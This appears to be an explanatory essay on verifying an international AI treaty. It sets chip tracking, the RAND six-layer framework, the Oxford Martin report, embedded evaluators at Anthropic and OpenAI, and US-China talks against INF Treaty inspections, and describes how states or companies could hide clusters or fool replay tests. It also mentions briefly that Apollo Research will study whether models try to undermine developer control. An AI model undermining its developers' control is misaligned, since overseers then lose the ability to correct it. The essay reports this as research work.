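Supply records give chip inspectors an advantage that INF inspectors lacked. The Soviet Union made its missiles in its own factories and kept the records. Most AI chips come from a few companies that sell to customers around the world and know roughly how many they have sold. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster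 built from existing chips.

A million chips would still be enough for 100 data centers of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who bought a chip does not always show where it is now. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, a range wide enough to suggest that little is known about the trade. China also makes some AI chips, and foreign inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records for those until they could monitor the factories.

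Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips as the main method and searching for secret data centers as a supplement. There are tens of thousands of data centers, probably only a small fraction of them house AI chips, and better methods of distributed training may let several small sites work together as one large one. A government looking only for big buildings could miss such a network completely. Chips, however, start out in a handful of factories, where inspectors can record them.

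If factory monitoring worked, the hidden stock could only shrink. Owners typically use AI chips for only a few years, so a secret stock would gradually become obsolete, as the INF negotiators expected hidden missiles to do within 13 years. But better training methods could make old chips more dangerous in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do work that would have needed 27,000 at the start. This is one reason the draft also restricts AI research, which is much more controversial than counting hardware.

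The owner of a secret cluster would not have to do anything as visible as the flight tests and outdoor exercises that a hidden missile force needs. AI training happens entirely indoors, and only the staff need to know about it. The draft therefore offers protection and asylum to employees who report secret data centers. The SS-23s in Eastern Europe came to light in a similar way, when East Germany's new government disclosed them.

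## Checking what AI chips compute, and who should inspect

An SS-20 missile could leave the Votkinsk plant only through a gate, and the INF Treaty banned owning one, regardless of how it was used. An AI agreement would have neither advantage, because model weights can leave a data center by cable and a permitted chip can do forbidden work.

Weights cost a lot to produce, but they are easy to send because the file is small. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection that carries 100 gigabits a second could send it out in less than three minutes. Inspectors could slow a leak by capping the outgoing connection. At one megabit a second, the same file would take about six months to send, but a company that serves millions of users needs a much faster connection.

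Counting chips would show how much computing power a country has. To verify rules on AI development, inspectors would also have to learn what the chips had computed, but the owners would want to keep their code, data and weights secret.

### What inspectors would need to know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, divide the problem into four questions:

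- Did the owner produce its models and their outputs in the way it declared?
- Do the declared models, code and data follow the rules?
- Do the declared jobs account for everything the known data centers did?
- Does anyone have a hidden data center, or a large scattered collection of chips?

Tracking chips and searching for sites would help answer the last question, but the other three concern how the chips are used. One possible rule would require developers, before widely releasing a powerful new model, to test how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the developer had tested the same model it released and had not secretly trained another.

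The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so universities and small companies would mostly be unaffected.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Three use equipment and three rely on people.

| Layer | How it works | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Secure designs that outsiders have examined, and chip makers willing to adopt them |
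| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | The devices, and software that can check a job from its traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other sensors estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat part of the declared jobs | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, trusted computers and better models of power use |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | No new technology |
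| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | No new technology |
| National intelligence | Each state uses spies, intercepted signals and hacking | No new technology |

Some chips already have the basic features that the first layer needs. Secure boot stops a chip from starting unapproved software, and Confidential Computing protects data while the chip is working on it. But inspectors would have to trust the company that made the chip. The United States and China would each have to rely on records from chips designed in the other country. Owners might also have to replace older chips that are not secure enough.

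Network taps would avoid some of this problem, because both countries could examine the devices before installation. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so their traffic contains evidence of what they are computing. Technicians could add taps to existing chips, though the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

The sensor layer depends partly on repeating some of the owner's training. During a training run, the owner regularly saves copies of the unfinished model. Inspectors pick random intervals between saved copies, and trusted computers repeat the training for each one, starting from the earlier copy and using the declared code and data. If the result matches the later copy, the owner probably described that interval honestly.

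Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and inspectors repeat 30 of them, using about 3 percent of the original run's computation. They would have about a 96 percent chance of finding a false interval if the owner lied about 100 of them, but only a 26 percent chance if it lied about ten. The canister openings at Votkinsk were also less likely to catch small violations. An owner might also design code or data to fool the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an unsolved problem.

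Repeating declared jobs would not reveal undeclared ones. For that, inspectors would need to estimate how much work the chips had done in total:

undeclared work = total work − declared work.

The estimate would have to be very accurate. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents does 900,000 chip-days of work in 90 days. Under the 2025 draft agreement, a banned training run is one that would take 16 chips about two years, or roughly 11,700 chip-days. This is 1.3 percent of the data center's total, so a slightly larger error could hide a banned run. In a data center ten times the size, the margin would be 0.13 percent.

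A treaty that dealt only with large projects could tolerate more error. A secret project using 2,000 chips for 60 days would make up 13 percent of the smaller data center's work. Even then, a power reading alone would not be enough, because some jobs do more calculations than others with the same electricity. Baker and colleagues want more research on how much power each kind of job should use.

### The Oxford Martin report

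In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate which agreements states could verify now and which after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable now | Verifiable after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
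| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could regulate data centers by installing special-purpose verification hardware in them and building a separate data center that both sides had checked. The separate data center would be used to test the owner's claims without revealing the owner's secrets.

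The report makes four pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, better methods will quickly increase what a given number of chips can do, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work too. Its forecast for data centers is therefore more impressive than if it had assumed a few large commercial sites.

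Five years may still be optimistic. CargoScan was one machine at one plant and used well-understood physics, yet more than two years passed between the treaty's signing and the first scans. Verification hardware for AI would have to work in many data centers, and each country would have to be satisfied that the other had not tampered with it. Meanwhile, the AI systems it was supposed to check would keep changing.

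### What inspectors could do meanwhile

Until the equipment is ready, an agreement could use the three layers that rely on people, along with chip counts and searches for hidden sites. Inspectors could interview a data center's engineers separately about their work and compare their answers with the declared jobs. Employees could report violations confidentially, and intelligence agencies could suggest whom to question.

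Baker and colleagues say these methods are the closest to being ready, but that nobody knows how well they would work, because this depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each participant independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, a project with 200 participants would have an 87 percent chance of exposure, compared with 18 percent for a project with 20. Governments would choose the most loyal people for secret work, so the real chance of exposure could be much lower.

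Inspectors could also verify that chips were idle. A shut-down data center uses very little electricity, so a meter and some seals would probably be enough to show that it stays shut. As with the SS-20, a halt would be easier to check than a limit. But companies use most of these chips for lawful work, so a halt would be far more expensive than giving up a class of missiles.

### Secrecy

At Votkinsk, inspectors could identify a missile from its outside dimensions and one length on an X-ray image, while learning very little about how it worked. Inspectors can also measure a data center's power use, heat and network traffic from outside, but these measurements would not show the purpose of a computation. Training a model to read medical scans could take as many chips and as much power as training one to attack computer networks. The difference is in the code and data, which the owner wants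 to keep secret.

A leak from an AI inspection would also do more damage than one from a missile inspection. An X-ray picture of an SS-25 might have helped American engineers understand the missile, but it would not have given the United States one. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model on their own chips.

One answer to this problem is a mutually checked data center, where both sides would examine the building and machines before anyone brought in secret material. The owner would then send encrypted code, data or weights, and a program approved by both sides would run the agreed tests. The only output would be the results, such as whether a training run had stayed below a limit.

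The two sides would probably argue over the inspection machines, as they did over CargoScan. The rules at Votkinsk barred any equipment that could do something unconnected with inspection. An ordinary computer would break that rule because it can run almost any program. This is a good reason to use special-purpose hardware, which both sides could examine more completely.

Mauricio Baker, the lead author of the RAND paper, argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, after certain preparations, the secrecy problems of AI verification would be no worse than those that nuclear agreements had already overcome. He meant that states had adopted at least one nuclear verification system that faced similar or greater secrecy problems, and that it had worked.

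He pointed out that nearly all countries had told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union had told each other where their missile bases were. Countries had also let inspectors and cameras near the sensitive centrifuges that enrich uranium. He reasoned that if countries could accept this, they could probably accept inspectors near AI chips.

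The weak point of the argument is Baker's assumption that researchers would first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing what was on them. In the nuclear cases, a cover over a warhead was enough to let inspectors stand close to it without learning its design. But checking an AI computation requires a machine to process the secret itself, and a cover cannot make that machine trustworthy.

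Later work supports Baker's conclusion only in part. In 2025 he and his colleagues still thought states could eventually verify such rules, but warned that many of the technologies did not exist or had not been rigorously tested. They expected that cheaters could get around the three equipment layers until researchers made substantial progress. Harack and colleagues also thought states could not yet verify rules on data-center computing.

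### Two states or a standing body

Under the INF Treaty, the two parties inspected each other. Other treaties assign inspections to an international organization, such as the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden brought together about 60 arms control specialists and students to look for lessons for AI in the centre's database of past agreements. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, used the same 99 mechanisms but counted 31 agreements.

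| Who inspects | Treaties between two parties (61 mechanisms) | Treaties with more parties (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95 percent | 53 percent |
| An organization created by the treaty or an existing one | 5 percent | 47 percent |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members would need a new organization. They think that hundreds of mutual inspections would be too hard to coordinate, and that a violator would find it harder to dismiss a neutral organization's findings as political. The organization would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to investigate anything unusual. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no country would have to accuse a powerful rival.

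The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look because they cover what negotiators wrote into treaties, not how well the inspections worked. Even among treaties with many members, slightly more than half the mechanisms left inspection to the parties. NATO countries coordinated hundreds of their own inspections under the CFE Treaty.

A third team from the Uppsala event gives a reason to prefer mutual inspection. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and how much access inspectors get. The three highest scores went to START (58.69), New START (56.84) and the INF Treaty (53.74). Treaties with many members generally scored lower, even when they covered equally dangerous weapons.

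Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow had similar reasons and abilities to demand strict inspection. This explanation fits the INF Treaty well, but not the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which ranked fourth with a score of 48.82. Only Iran had to admit inspectors, and they came from the IAEA. A standing body like the IAEA can therefore have strong powers if the inspected country is under enough pressure to accept them.

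The IAEA's history shows that such a body can also start with too little power. Its standard agreements focused on declared nuclear facilities, and Baker's 2023 study notes that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret ones without the inspectors noticing. Iraq's secret program even used buildings next to declared sites. After that program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA drew up additional agreements that let inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. Baker thinks AI inspectors could likewise start with limited powers, provided the treaty makes those powers easy to expand later.

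An international organization also has an advantage when someone suspects cheating. According to Chennery and colleagues, international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for checking a challenge, but only about a fifth of all mechanisms. Intelligence agencies can pass a tip to the IAEA, whose findings other countries are more likely to believe. The United States had no such body when it suspected a hidden Soviet missile.

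An agreement mainly between the United States and China would probably begin with mutual inspection, as nearly all two-party agreements have. The two countries would have little reason to let a new organization decide how much access each gets. Other countries that make chips or host large data centers would still have to admit the inspectors, as the countries where missiles were based did under the INF Treaty. They might prefer inspectors from a neutral organization to American and Chinese officials. Chennery and colleagues instead suggest that governments first oversee AI companies directly while preparing an international inspectorate.

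### Dual use, pay and speed

Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise three objections to comparing AI with arms control. The most serious is dual use. They write that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, but the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether a capability was dangerous instead of checking for a banned object.

INF inspectors could tell a legal SS-25 from a banned SS-20 by the length of one stage. Inspectors would find it harder to judge AI models, because no single measurement distinguishes a dangerous model from a useful one. A treaty could avoid some of these judgments by limiting the amount of computation, but a limit low enough to prevent dangerous models would also rule out some harmless ones.

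Pay is probably an easier problem to solve. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But 100 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, about the price of 1,600 H100 chips in 2025. American planners expected the INF inspections to cost more than twice that in 1988 dollars. Many tasks, such as checking serial numbers and guarding exits, would also not require a leading AI researcher. Keeping inspectors from moving to the companies they had inspected may be harder.

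The speed of change in AI is a bigger problem. The rules of the 1997 chemical weapons treaty still mostly work because the weapons have changed little, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. The INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission needed 18 months to produce its main memorandum on procedures. If an AI commission took as long, its rules could be obsolete by the time it finished them.

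### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 two American AI companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had promised this in September and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work with "employee-like access."

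OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to review the company's own tests.

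These evaluators resemble the INF monitors in living with an organization that has secrets to protect. Their legal position is quite different.

| | Americans at Votkinsk | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of their rights | Treaty | The company's commitment | Agreement with the company |
| Access | Outside the plant, with a right to check what left | Inside, similar to an employee's | Inside, within an agreed scope |
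| Equipment | Their own | Supplied by Anthropic | OpenAI supplies tools and computing |
| Readers of their reports | The two governments | The public | The public |
| Host's power over reports | Could add comments | Can require redactions | Can ask for redactions |

The United States paid to keep its inspectors at Votkinsk, so they did not depend on the Soviet plant for money. Anthropic provides workspace and equipment to the AI evaluator METR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR also has substantial money from elsewhere, if the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026 comes mainly from independent donors. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

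Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, remove evidence from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still tell readers that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

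OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing anything it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

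Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety group, noted that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

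The biggest difference from the INF Treaty is that AI companies have the right to refuse inspectors access. The United States could treat the Soviet refusal to use CargoScan as a treaty violation, while an evaluator refused access by an AI company can complain publicly or leave. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is no real check because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges is right about METR's legal power but underrates publicity. A company that expelled its evaluators would have to explain why, and the explanation would probably damage its reputation.

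The evaluators still see far more than the INF monitors did. OpenAI's assessors can examine unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on their task. Companies can evidently tolerate outsiders near their most valuable secrets if they choose the outsiders and control what becomes public. An inspector from a rival government would be much harder to accept, because the inspector would report to the people the company is trying to keep its secrets from.

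### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024 a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

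Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported on 24 September that the new U.S.-China dialogue on AI had just held its first session. Two days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. In its account of the talks, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

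The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It would be very hard for inspectors to check whether either country kept such a promise. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of those they considered, partly because armies would not want foreigners examining the weapons.

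The agreements the United States and China have announced so far provide for dialogue, incident reports and human involvement in military decisions. They do not give either country a right to inspect the other's chips or data centers, though officials may have discussed one privately. The leaders also differ on how far cooperation should go, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

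Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the United States and China have not resolved their dispute over American restrictions on chip sales either. The dispute would complicate even a first count of chips. An honest Chinese declaration would have to include chips smuggled in against American law, so China would probably want assurances about those chips before telling the United States where they were.
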